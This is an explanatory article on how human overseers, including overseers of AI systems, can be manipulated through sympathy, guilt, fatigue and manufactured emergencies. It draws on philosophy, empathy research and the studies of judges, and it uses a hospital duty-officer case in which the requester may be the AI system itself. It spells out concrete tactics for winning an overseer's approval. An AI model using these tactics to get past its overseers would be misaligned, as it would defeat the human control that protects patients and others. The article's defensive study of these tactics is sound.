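# How human overseers can be manipulated through their values and emotions

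## What overseers do and what counts as manipulating them

A human overseer is a person with the authority to approve, refuse, correct, rate or stop what another person or an AI system does. Manipulating overseers means getting a decision from them by exploiting their feelings, sense of duty or circumstances instead of offering good reasons. Spies and fraudsters did this to clerks, guards and officials long before computers existed. Researchers have taken a new interest in it because companies and governments now rely on overseers to catch the failures of AI systems, and those systems can write moving messages to their overseers.

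Adversaries mostly exploit traits that employers look for. A hospital wants a night manager who worries about patients, and a software company wants a reviewer who feels bad about needlessly delaying a colleague's work. Someone who felt no pity would be safe from false appeals to it, but would probably be slow to act in a real emergency.

### Who overseers are

Overseers work in many jobs, few of which have the word "overseer" in the title. A rater compares two answers from an AI model and marks the better one, and developers train the model on those marks. An official decides whether a case deserves an exception to a rule. An evaluator tests a system before release and reports whether it looks safe enough. A code reviewer accepts or rejects a change that a colleague or an AI agent proposes. An executive can withdraw a product.

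In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define AI oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. They distinguish layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient oversees in real time. A designer who watches the same tool drift over many cases and eventually retrains it does what they call systemic oversight. A hospital's compliance officer, who can order retraining on the strength of patient reports, enforces regulations and contracts. An attacker who fools the radiologist spoils one report, but one who fools the designer, or enough of the raters, can affect everyone who uses the system afterwards.

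An attacker who cannot break a system's access controls may need only one person's approval to get past them. Gaube and colleagues call human oversight a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical safeguards leave some risk. Hard cases therefore go to human overseers by design. Overseers also have discretion, usually because the people who wrote the rules knew they could not foresee everything. If an attacker manipulates an overseer into approving a request, the approval looks legitimate in the log. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, and a manipulated overseer creates much the same illusion.

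The attacker may also be the AI system being overseen. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where people lose control of them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that a Google model could already change people's beliefs and behaviour in studies with 10,101 participants.

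### A request late in the shift

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI system to plan beds and order supplies, but forbids it to alter medication records. Overnight, only the duty officer can override access rules in an emergency. Near the end of a twelve-hour shift, the officer receives a request to let the system write to one ward's medication records. The sender could be a doctor, a technician, an impostor or the AI system itself.

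In the honest version, the sender explains that the pharmacy's own software has crashed, attaches the error log, cites the clause on outages in the access rules and gives the number of the on-call pharmacist, who can confirm it all. This is rational persuasion, which gives a person true and relevant reasons and leaves them free to weigh them, so the officer may still refuse. Akbulut and colleagues include that freedom in their definition, under which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny.

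If the pharmacy software is running normally and the sender knows this but reports a crash anyway, the sender is using deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief.

Another sender tells no lies, but knows that the officer once froze during an emergency and is still ashamed of it, so the sender's message brings up that night. The sender then writes again every ten minutes until the officer approves the request, mainly to make the messages stop. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or degrading a person's reasoning, because the officer approved out of shame and weariness instead of weighing the reasons for the request. If the sender had threatened to get the officer fired, that would be coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening harm or removing their acceptable alternatives. Coercion differs from manipulation in that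 the officer may still be reasoning clearly when giving in.

Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. Other writers list deception and manipulation side by side. The choice matters little as long as we remember that a person can manipulate without saying anything false.

Manipulation differs from coercion partly in degree. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews rival accounts of the difference, including one by Michael Kligman and Charles Culver that reserves "coercion" for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A colleague who will sulk if an officer refuses a request is exerting manipulative pressure, while a superior who will end the officer's career is coercing them. Sensible people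 will disagree about some cases in between.

Secrecy is a poor guide to whether influence is manipulative. Bengio and colleagues report that experts often describe manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, also stresses how often it works covertly. Noggle responds to such accounts with the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, where the target usually knows exactly what the other person wants. The officer with ten messages in the inbox also knows what the sender wants. Overseers trained only to look for hidden motives would miss these tactics.

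Manipulation has no generally accepted definition. Some philosophers think it bypasses reason, others see it as trickery or as pressure, and Shlomo Cohen argues that the word covers a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Massimo Renzo thinks the manipulator uses the target's reasoning for the manipulator's own ends. On his view, even an overseer who reasons carefully can be manipulated by someone who chooses what information they start from.

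Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of manipulation, which is always present, from harm in the outcome, which may or may not follow. The officer whom the shaming messages wore down might, by luck, have granted access that the ward really needed. The method was still bad, and it will work just as well when the ward doesn't need access. They judge an outcome as bad if the change goes against the target's own interest. This measure fits overseers badly because the officer decides on behalf of others, and a bad approval may greatly harm the patients without harming the officer.

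### When a feeling is a fair reason

Not every emotional message to an overseer is manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work through something other than the merits of an argument, and it often does work that way. But Noggle points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does, or of crashes caused by texting while driving, are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. An appeal to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and hardly anyone thinks all such appeals are manipulative.

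Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* describes two philosophical views of what emotions do when people deliberate. On the milder view, people perceive what they value through their emotions, so the officer's alarm at a wrong dose is part of how the officer sees that the dose matters. On the stronger view, a moral judgement is a feeling, and people find reasons afterwards to justify it. If the stronger view is correct, whoever controls the feeling controls the decision. Even if only the milder view is correct, an overseer cannot decide well by setting feeling aside.

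Noggle proposed a way to judge which appeals to emotion are fair in 1996. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, ranks it as the most significant effort to clarify the concept of manipulation. In Noggle's account, a belief falls short of its standard if it is false, an emotion if it is not appropriate to the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice at hand. Manipulation is the attempt to make another person's mental states fall short in these ways. An overseer facing an emotional appeal can therefore ask whether the feeling fits the facts and whether it bears on the decision.

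In one version of the officer's case, the message truthfully describes a patient in danger. The patient's record shows the wrong dose, the next infusion is due within the hour, and the AI system could correct the entry if it had access. Alarm is the right response, and it is directly relevant to the officer's decision. The sender has not manipulated anyone, however vivid the message is. The officer still does not have to say yes, since a phone call to the ward might stop the infusion sooner and leave the rule intact.

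In another version, the sender has invented the patient. The officer's alarm fits the story, but the story is false. Because the alarm feels exactly as it would if the patient were real, the officer can't discover the deception by introspection, but can by calling the ward.

Manipulation is harder to recognize when the story behind it is true. A sender may accurately describe a dying child on the ward while requesting access that would change nothing about the child's treatment. Grief and pity fit the facts but have no bearing on the request. An officer who verifies the story will find it true and may feel more bound to help than before. The officer can expose the appeal by asking what the access would do for this patient.

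Other institutions have set similar standards. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave, permits appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", nearly the same two conditions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines exempt emotional appeals from that ban if the system is transparent and gives accurate information. This exemption doesn't require relevance, so it might well cover a system that openly told the officer the truth about the dying child.

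The test leaves open whose view of the facts should count. On Noggle's original account, it is the influencer's, so a nurse who sincerely but wrongly reports that a patient is in danger has not manipulated anyone. Jason Hanna and others ask instead whether the feeling the report causes is in fact misplaced. The first reading seems fairer for deciding whether to blame the nurse. The second is more useful to the officer, who usually cannot know what the sender believes or intends, because a false alarm is a bad basis for granting access whether or not anyone meant it as a trick.

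Pressure such as nagging or emotional blackmail need not give the target any false belief or unfitting emotion. The officer who gives in to the tenth message may see the situation accurately. Noggle has since suggested that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, though he concedes in his encyclopedia article that this idea may not convince everyone. Whether or not he is right, checking the content of an appeal will not catch an attack that works by repetition.

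### Whether a machine can manipulate

If the sender is an AI system, it may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. Noggle lists several positions on whether it can still manipulate people: manipulation doesn't require intent, it does require intent and so machines never manipulate, or machines manipulate in a looser sense. Michael Klenk offers another option, that manipulation is a kind of carelessness in which people are influenced without regard to whether the method shows them any reasons. Some would look for that carelessness in the system's designer.

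The position that machines never manipulate is impractical because software can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Software that tried thousands of wordings on duty officers and kept whichever ones won approval might settle on messages about dying children. The officers would be no better off than if someone had planned it. Bengio and colleagues describe unintended effects of this kind in products that developers have tuned to hold users' attention. The AI Act's ban likewise covers techniques that distort behaviour even where nobody had that objective. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, records that the ban has been in force since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception for incidental results where the company took suitable precautions.

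The definition of manipulation above is based on how the influence works, so a machine's influence can count as manipulation. The definition of deception includes the word "deliberately", so calling an AI system's false statement deceptive is a claim about what goes on inside the system, which needs separate evidence.

### Three routes to an approval

An adversary who wants the officer's approval can try to change what the officer feels. The invented patient and the dying child are examples, as are flattery and induced guilt. The two questions about fit and relevance are designed for such attempts.

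A manipulator can also leave the duty officer's feelings alone and change what the officer's duties require. Noggle retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is about to kill himself. The police officer takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist on duty sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in with such a request. She admits him without holding a false belief or feeling misplaced pity. The equivalent in the duty officer's hospital would be to actually crash the pharmacy software. The outage and the danger to patients would then be real, so the emergency clause would apply. When the manipulator uses the person's own conscience instead of a rulebook, some philosophers call it moral coercion.

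Last, the sender can exploit the conditions under which the officer decides. The sender can wait for the end of the shift, set a deadline of four minutes, choose a night when no colleague is around to consult, or begin weeks earlier with small requests that nobody would refuse. Michael Cholbi has argued that wearing down a person's resistance can produce intentions that do not reflect the person's considered values. He relies on "ego depletion", the disputed theory that self-control runs low with use. Even if the theory is wrong, the officer may approve a request at five in the morning that they would have turned down at nine in the evening, given the same facts and rules.

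## How sympathy and guilt distort judgement

Sympathy can lead an overseer to make an unfair decision even if the overseer believes nothing false. A message makes one person's suffering vivid, and the overseer focuses on that person and overlooks everyone else the decision affects. An exception to the rules then starts to feel like simple kindness.

Empathy means feeling what another person seems to feel, or taking their point of view. Compassion means concern for another's welfare, and a person can have it without sharing the other's feelings. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who ran the best-known experiments on the subject, studied what he calls empathic concern, a family of feelings that includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. He often produced it by asking people to imagine how someone else felt, so his experiments involve both empathy and compassion.

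### From one vivid case to an exception

In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson attributes empathic concern to seeing that someone is in need and caring about that person's welfare. A sender writing about a patient can establish the need with symptoms and a prognosis, and can make the reader care by adding a first name, an age and a remark about what the patient misses most at home. Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues point out in *Paradoxes of person-centred care* (2020) that people also feel more empathy for those they like and those who resemble them. A sender who knows that the overseer has a young daughter will presumably write about a young girl.

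Summer Meranius and colleagues describe empathy as a powerful motive that often makes people focus on one individual and forget others. Writing about nursing, they worry that nurses who try to treat each patient as a whole person will favour the patients in front of them. The people an exception would harm are usually a group, and Decety (2021) notes that people feel less empathy for individuals in groups than for one identifiable victim. Often nobody knows which member of the group will be harmed.

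In 2013 the family of a ten-year-old American girl who needed new lungs campaigned against a rule that gave older patients priority for adult lungs. Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, told a congressional hearing that about 40 very ill people over twelve were also waiting in Pennsylvania alone. The public had heard the girl's story but knew only how many others were waiting. A commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre (2013) argues that the family was right to protest if the rule was unjust. But if the rule was fair, any lungs the girl gained through the campaign would come from someone equally in need.

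Empathy need not narrow a person's concern. Law (2025) discusses people who donate organs to distant others, and research on these donors suggests that empathy can also motivate impartial care. But such people are rare, so employers can't count on hiring them as overseers.

### A child on a waiting list

In 1995 Batson and three colleagues published two experiments in which empathy conflicted with fairness. In the better-known one, volunteers listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a brave, bright ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. Sheri was fictional, but the volunteers believed she was real and on the waiting list of a charity for dying children.

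Before the interview, the researchers told half the volunteers to stay detached from Sheri's feelings. They told the other half to imagine those feelings and to "feel the full impact" of what she had been through. All the volunteers heard the same interview and then had the chance to move Sheri up the list, past other children with higher priority, who would then have to wait longer.

About three-quarters of the volunteers who had imagined her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those who had stayed detached. HotAir's *Why empathy is bad* (2016) quotes these figures from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues against relying on empathy as a moral guide.

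Both groups had the same facts, so the facts cannot explain the gap. It is unclear which instruction caused it, because no third group listened without any instruction. The appeal to imagination may have made people partial, or the advice to stay detached may have made them fairer than usual. Probably both happened to some extent. Even among the listeners who were trying to stay detached, a third moved Sheri up.

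In the other experiment, volunteers acted as supervisors and assigned two workers to two tasks, one clearly better than the other. Supervisors who had not been led to feel empathy mostly chose fairly. Those who had imagined one worker's feelings were more likely to give that worker the better task. Afterwards, the supervisors who had played favourites still agreed with the others that favouritism was less fair and less moral than choosing impartially, so they had acted on a desire that outweighed their concern for fairness.

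Sympathy may change an overseer's sense of what is fair. In a recent experiment, *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 participants judged a 90–10 split of money. When the researchers had first made them feel concern for the person responsible, their average fairness rating for the split rose from 1.15 to 2.16, and their moral outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94. They still considered the split unfair, but less so. With so few participants, the size of the shift is uncertain, but if it is real, overseers who stop to ask themselves whether something is fair will sometimes judge it more leniently because of sympathy.

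Considerate people, whom employers would normally be glad to hire, may be the easiest to manipulate through sympathy. *Social value orientation modulates fairness decision-making in empathic contexts* reports that induced empathy made people accept unfair offers more often, and that the increase was larger among "prosocial" participants, who habitually give weight to what others receive.

Sympathy can also distort the judgement of overseers who only rate work and never grant exceptions. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) had participants evaluate a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. The researchers led some participants to feel compassion for the writer, and these participants told more kind lies about the essay. So did participants who were more compassionate by temperament. An evaluator who feels sorry for a team whose product is failing may soften a report in the same way,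 and would probably consider this tactful.

### One victim against many

Charities often feature a single child in their appeals instead of mortality figures, on the theory that people give more to a particular victim than to a statistical one. This tendency is called the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to test cleanly because identifying a victim usually gives donors information about them, and donors may be responding to that information. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) avoided this problem by determining who the victim was without revealing anything about them. In the laboratory study, people were more willing to compensate others who had lost money if the losers had already been picked than if the draw was still to come.

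*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) describes a series of field experiments that taught or prompted some people to notice that donors treat identified and statistical victims differently. Those people gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. Training that warns overseers about vivid cases might likewise make an officer less sympathetic to the patient in the message but no more sympathetic to the patients the message leaves out.

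Later research has found the identifiable victim effect to be weak or absent. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation was stronger when donors saw a photograph of a single child in poverty. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated and extended the 2007 work and found no effect. A replication atlas lists one failed replication of *Sympathy and callousness*. Even at the top of the atlas's confidence interval, identification would account for 0.3% of the variation in giving.

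Another classic result also failed to replicate. In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov reported that the effect appeared only for a single victim and that empathic emotions drove it. Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated that experiment in a preregistered study of 2,003 Americans, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024). People were no more willing to contribute for one identified victim than for one unidentified victim.

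So identifying a victim seems to do little by itself, at least in charitable giving. Batson's result could still hold, because both of his groups heard about the same named child and differed only in how they listened. Neither replication tested whether people who imagine a child's pain will move that child ahead of others in a queue. Still, Batson's experiments were small and came from the same research tradition as the findings that failed to replicate, so his figures of three-quarters and one-third deserve some caution until someone repeats the study on the scale of those replications. If his result holds, overseers should worry more about being asked to imagine that a child is their own than about being shown a name and a photograph.

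### Sympathetic litigants and professional judges

Judges, unlike students and online volunteers, swear an oath to put their feelings aside, and most say they can. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested this on about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada. Each judge read a short hypothetical case and ruled on it. The legal question was the same in every version of a case, but the people involved differed, and no judge knew that other versions existed.

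In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and the judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Some read that he was a father trying to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. Others read that a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down someone who had stolen from it. His motive had no bearing on the definition of forgery. Even so, 60% of the judges ruled against the man hired by the cartel and 44% against the father.

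The other cases followed the same plan. The table gives the share of judges who ruled in favour of each party.

| Question for the judge | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party |
|---|---|---|
| Is a false visa in a real passport forgery? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's hired man: 40% |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old on probation: 54% |
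| Is a policy of strip-searching everyone entering jail unconstitutional? | Student protester suing alone: 84% | Armed robber suing alone: 50% |
| Can bankruptcy wipe out this credit card debt? | Debtor who visited a sick mother: 52% | Debtor who went on a spring break trip: 32% |
| Should the court exclude drugs found after a doubtful test? | Janitor with a marijuana joint: 56% | Janitor with heroin: 45% |

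The last gap might be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the bankruptcy case, Wistrich and colleagues concede that a judge could reasonably think the dutiful child less likely to have planned a fraud. Neither explanation applies to the first three gaps.

Experience did not reliably protect judges. The visa case swayed new and long-serving judges by similar amounts, and the bankruptcy judges were doing a task they had done hundreds of times. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, at 76% and 74%. But judges in New York City's criminal court, who also specialise, had the widest gap of any group, at 81% and 38%.

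The strip-search case comes closest to testing whether sympathy works by making judges overlook other people. When some judges read that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of a whole class of arrestees, support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber barely changed, from 50% to 51%. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the class action reminded judges of everyone else who passes through a jail, most of whom resemble the robber more than the student. The difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07), so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that partiality shrinks when judges think about the people who are absent.

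The judges also favoured a defendant from their own state. When they set punitive damages against a businessman who had poisoned a lake and a swimmer, the median award was $1 million if he lived in the judge's state and $1.5 million if he did not.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges were aware their feelings affected their rulings. A judge who liked the father probably thought about the wording of the statute and found the lenient reading slightly more convincing. If overseers reason the same way, they will log a sincere and respectable explanation, and a later reviewer will find nothing odd in it.

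These results have limits. The characters were extreme opposites, yet the visa ruling shifted by only sixteen percentage points, so most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. All the legal questions were close or vague, and the researchers do not think that judges would defy a clear law out of pity. In an earlier version of the strip-search case, 60 Ohio appellate judges were, if anything, harder on a Catholic nun than on an armed robber, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also never measured what the judges felt. In *Why Choose?*, the law professor Terry Maroney thinks the experiments have little to do with the wider role of emotion in judging. She does consider them strong evidence that general liking and disliking can sway a legal ruling, and that effect would be enough for an adversary.

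### Guilt, and why it backfires

Guilt, unlike sympathy, is about one's own conduct. A guilt appeal is a message meant to make people feel responsible for some past or future harm, and it normally presents granting the request as a way to stop feeling guilty.

People who feel guilty because they have just done something wrong agree more readily to a later request, according to *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's review of the experiments. Messages that try to create guilt are less reliable at persuading people. In O'Keefe's meta-analysis, more explicit appeals made people feel guiltier than milder ones did but persuaded them less.

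Anger probably explains much of this. In 1995 Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto showed working mothers advertisements with mild, moderate or strong guilt appeals. The moderate ones made the mothers feel guiltiest, while the strong ones mainly annoyed them. When people notice that someone is trying to make them feel bad, they start judging the sender and stop considering the request. They may also think the accusation is unjust, which makes rejecting it easier than making amends. And an appeal that leaves only one decent answer threatens their freedom to decide, and people tend to defend that freedom even when they might have said yes.

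Professionals may notice emotional manipulation sooner than most people. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges respond less than jurors to emotional appeals and are more sensitive to lawyers' attempts to manipulate them. Because judges hear apologies so often, they may grow used to them or even become cynical. The same may well happen to a duty officer who has read a hundred messages claiming that a patient will die without immediate access. That helps against impostors but is dangerous when the claim is true.

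But resentment doesn't guarantee refusal. A mother who dislikes an advertisement can turn the page, but an officer has to answer a request, and may approve it resentfully just to be rid of the sender. A careful manipulator would avoid provoking resentment. Instead of writing "her death will be on your conscience", the sender might write "I know you did everything you could last time", and leave the officer to infer the accusation. The sender could also arrange a small lapse for the officer to feel guilty about, perhaps by burying a routine query where the officer would miss it, and then kindly mention that the ward had waited two hours for a reply.

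Noggle's two questions, whether an emotion fits the facts and whether it bears on the decision, work well on guilt. Guilt fits the facts only if the officer did something wrong, and it bears on the decision only if approving the request would put that wrong right. An officer who once froze in an emergency may have good reason to regret it, but opening the medication records tonight will not put it right.

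### The duty officer's decision

Suppose the request for access to the medication records comes with a paragraph about Maya, who is six, has an unexplained fever and keeps asking for her dog. The rule against access protects every patient on the ward, because a system that can correct one dose can also corrupt thirty, but the message mentions only Maya. The officer can take the other patients into account by asking whether the same request would deserve approval if it concerned a rude man of fifty with a sprained wrist. If the answer changes, sympathy for Maya is influencing the decision.

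The results from the judges suggest that sympathy will not sway most officers when the rule plainly forbids the access. It can influence them more when an emergency clause uses a term like "serious risk" and leaves the officer to decide what is serious. Sympathy swayed the judges in cases that were just as open to interpretation.

Nobody ran these experiments on duty officers, who may be more or less easily swayed than the people studied. The judges faced no appeal court and no real litigant. An officer who will have to explain the decision in the morning may be more careful, but a real child two floors away will stir stronger feelings than a page of text. The judges had to choose between two rulings, and Batson's volunteers could help Sheri only by making other children wait. The officer can ring the ward and ask a nurse to correct the entry by hand, which should make sympathy less dangerous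 if the officer thinks of doing so.

The averages may also understate the danger, because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose 2 in 100 officers would approve a plain request and 3 in 100 would approve a moving one. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect the difference, and a single hospital would never notice it. But if the attacker writes to 50 hospitals and needs only one approval, the moving request raises the chance of success from about 64% to 78%.

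## When moral commitments are turned against the person who holds them

An overseer with no misplaced pity, false beliefs or errors in reasoning can still do what an adversary wants. If an attacker really has crashed the hospital's pharmacy software, the duty officer who opens the medication records may be making the best decision available. Noggle's two questions don't help much against this kind of moral coercion, which some philosophers call moral blackmail, because the officer's alarm passes both.

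### How moral coercion works

In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) describes moral coercion as deliberately making someone choose between two harms, each to a different third party. "Choosing" a harm includes causing it, helping someone else cause it, or letting it happen. One harm is worse from an impartial standpoint, and the coercer wants the lesser one to happen. The coercer closes off every way of avoiding both, expecting the target to see a moral reason to choose the lesser harm.

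In Bazargan's leading example, a villain will kill fifty hostages unless you kill one innocent person she hates. Bazargan calls this active moral coercion because the villain makes a threat. Passive moral coercion needs no threat. Suppose the villain is on a rooftop and has no clear shot at her enemy in the alley below. She throws a bomb towards thirty children at the dead end, guessing that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only other direction, towards her enemy. The passer-by may never learn that anyone planned it.

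The duty officer could face either kind. An attacker might threaten the officer, writing "give the system access or the pharmacy stays down", or might quietly crash the software and wait for the officer to invoke the emergency clause. In the second case the attacker makes no threat, and the officer sees only an outage.

Moral coercion requires the coercer to change the facts, not merely report them. A sunbather who points out a drowning child to a swimmer gives the swimmer a duty to help, but this isn't coercion. It would be coercion if the sunbather had pushed the child in to make the swimmer act. A nurse who truthfully reports a dangerous dose likewise isn't coercing anyone. Bazargan sets aside cases where the coercer only pretends that the greater harm will happen. These are easier for an overseer, who could expose the pretence with a phone call. If an outage is real, calling to check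 only strengthens the case for approval.

Bazargan thinks the coercer wrongs the target as well as the people in danger, by "hacking" the target's aims. The coercer arranges things so that having a goal makes the target less successful at achieving it. An adulterer who didn't mind exposure would have nothing to fear from a blackmailer. Likewise, if the officer had cared nothing for patients and the attacker had known it, the attacker would have had no reason to crash the software, and the patients would have been safer that night.

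Moral coercion can also be harder to escape than the ordinary kind. Someone threatened with a personal loss may choose to bear it, but someone with decisive moral reasons to comply cannot refuse without doing wrong. Bazargan concedes that a person who holds an absolute rule against causing harm is an exception. Making the results of refusal worse gives such a person no reason to comply. This is partly why fixed rules for overseers are appealing, though an absolutist in the alley would let thirty children die.

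### The dog on the doorstep

Keller (2016), in *Moral Blackmail and the Family*, defines moral blackmail as forcing a person to do something by manipulating her circumstances so that it would be wrong to do anything else. Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, adapts two of Keller's examples. In one, a dog owner who wants a holiday asks you to look after the dog, and you refuse. The owner leaves the dog on your doorstep anyway, knowing that you think it wrong to let a dog die, and you end up looking after it. In the other, an official wants to cut teachers' pay, and the teachers' best way to prevent this is to strike. The official announces the cut just before the exams, when students most need their teachers, and the teachers stay at work.

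This idea is broader than Bazargan's. Looking after the dog harms no third party, so Bazargan would count that case as only partial moral coercion. Overseers can face both kinds. Opening the medication records exposes other patients to harm, while a manager who leaves a night shift uncovered, knowing that the officer will stay on, is doing much the same as the person who left the dog.

Software reviewers can face a choice much like the teachers'. A supplier could submit a hospital's new dosing software for safety approval on Thursday after arranging for the old software to shut down on Friday. A reviewer who finds a worrying fault must then approve the new software or leave the wards with none over the weekend. Everything the supplier has told the reviewer may be true. A badly run project could produce the same dates by accident, and the reviewer would usually have no way to tell whether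 the timing was deliberate.

People with duties of care are especially vulnerable to manipulation through their moral commitments, and Keller (2018) explains why in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*. Fiduciaries, who have a legal or professional duty to act in another's interests, can develop a special relationship with the people they serve. This relationship can create moral obligations that go beyond the job, and the beneficiary or an outsider sometimes controls how those obligations develop. Keller connects this with the injustice that women suffer because they do most of the work in the caring professions.

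Huget (2020), in *Care Workers on Strike*, describes how this feels to teachers and nurses. A strike by car workers mainly affects their employer's profits, but nurses who strike leave patients who depend on them. Nurses who struck in Vermont in 2018 worried seriously about leaving patients with replacements. In Oakland, California, a patient died during a 2011 strike after a replacement nurse made an error. A former nursing home assistant recalled weighing her legally guaranteed fifteen-minute breaks against the residents' immediate needs. Employers and politicians add to the pressure by accusing strikers of abandoning the people in their care. Huget would blame the employers who create such choices.

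A study summarised in the National Communication Association's *You have to be willing to make the sacrifice* goes further and treats schoolteachers' sense of obligation as a means of controlling them. But those teachers also took part in a walkout, and Huget's nurses went on strike, so people can care about others and still refuse. It probably helped that they acted together, which a duty officer alone at five in the morning cannot do.

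Overseers can acquire obligations in the way Keller describes. An officer who has sorted out one ward's emergencies for years becomes the person the ward calls when everything else fails. No contract requires the officer to help, but the officer would feel that refusing let the ward down, and might be right. Anyone who can direct problems to the officer can build that reliance on purpose. An employer can create the same reliance without hostile intent, by staffing nights so thinly that every refusal leaves somebody without help.

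Pressure of this kind is sometimes fair. Lai discusses protesters who lock themselves to railway tracks to stop coal trains. Lai assumes that the mining company ought to stop exporting coal, and argues that the protesters only give it another reason to do what it already should. By contrast, Lai assumes that abortion is permissible, and argues that protesters who chain themselves together inside an abortion clinic commit moral blackmail because they turn a permissible act into a wrong one. For such pressure to be fair, Lai also requires that protesters endanger only themselves and that their cause be important enough to justify the disruption.

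The officer can use Lai's distinction to ask whether the approval was due before the sender changed the situation. A doctor who refuses to leave the office until the officer signs a long-overdue safety fix is being disruptive, but is hardly blackmailing the officer. But sincere people on both sides of a dispute tend to think they were already in the right, so the officer has to judge the request without relying on the sender's conviction.

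### Jim and the captives

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a traveller, Jim, who arrives in a small South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Jim can't overpower the soldiers, and the captives beg him to accept.

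Williams used the case against utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best overall results. He suspected that Jim should shoot, but objected to how easily utilitarians reach that answer. They count the deaths and ignore whether Jim or the captain would do the killing. Philosophers have since used the case to ask whether it matters that a person set up the choice. If a rockfall had trapped twenty people and Jim could free nineteen only by killing one, the numbers would be the same, so perhaps the answer should be too.

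Alexander (1984), in *Another Look at Moral Blackmail*, finds the captain's offer in the square more problematic than the rockfall only because Jim has to predict what a free agent will do rather than natural events. The captain might relent if Jim refuses, or shoot the other nineteen even after Jim complies. The same uncertainty applies to an attacker's promise to restore the pharmacy software in return for access, so an officer should give that promise much less weight than an engineer's estimate of when the software will be running again.

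Bazargan also sees a moral difference. Many philosophers think it is worse to cause a death intentionally than as a side effect. The passer-by who throws the bomb away from the children doesn't mean to kill anyone, but the villain does intend the death, and the passer-by carries out her plan. Bazargan therefore thinks the passer-by should weigh the death as heavily as an intentional killing. People also have some right to refuse to be used in this way, which can decide the matter when the two harms are close. Neither point is likely to justify Jim in refusing to shoot. He would be killing intentionally anyway, and nineteen lives probably outweigh his right not to be used. If there were only two captives, he might have a better case for refusing.

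Critics deny that coercion changes what the target ought to do. In one counterexample, a manager must make somebody redundant and fairly draws Brenda's name from a hat. A colleague who hates Brenda has been telling the manager lies about her, hoping to get her fired. The manager's choice harms Brenda just as the colleague wanted, yet it seems no worse than making anyone else redundant. Bazargan could reply that the colleague's plan didn't work as intended, since the manager chose Brenda by a random draw.

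A variation on the alley case is harder to answer. Suppose the passer-by can throw the bomb towards either the villain's enemy or a stranger. If the death the villain intends counts for more, the passer-by should throw it towards the stranger. That seems unfair to the stranger, who has as much right to live as the enemy. The critics would have the passer-by toss a coin, and they seem to be right.

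The two sides also disagree about what the target owes afterwards. Bazargan argues that coercion does not in itself reduce a person's responsibility. On this view, the passer-by is as responsible for throwing the villain's bomb as for throwing a leftover wartime bomb that rolled off the roof, and may owe compensation if nobody can make the villain pay. The critics agree that coercion makes no difference to responsibility, but think someone who took the only permissible option owes nothing, whether or not they were coerced. A hospital that reviews an officer's approval after a manufactured outage will have to take a position on this.

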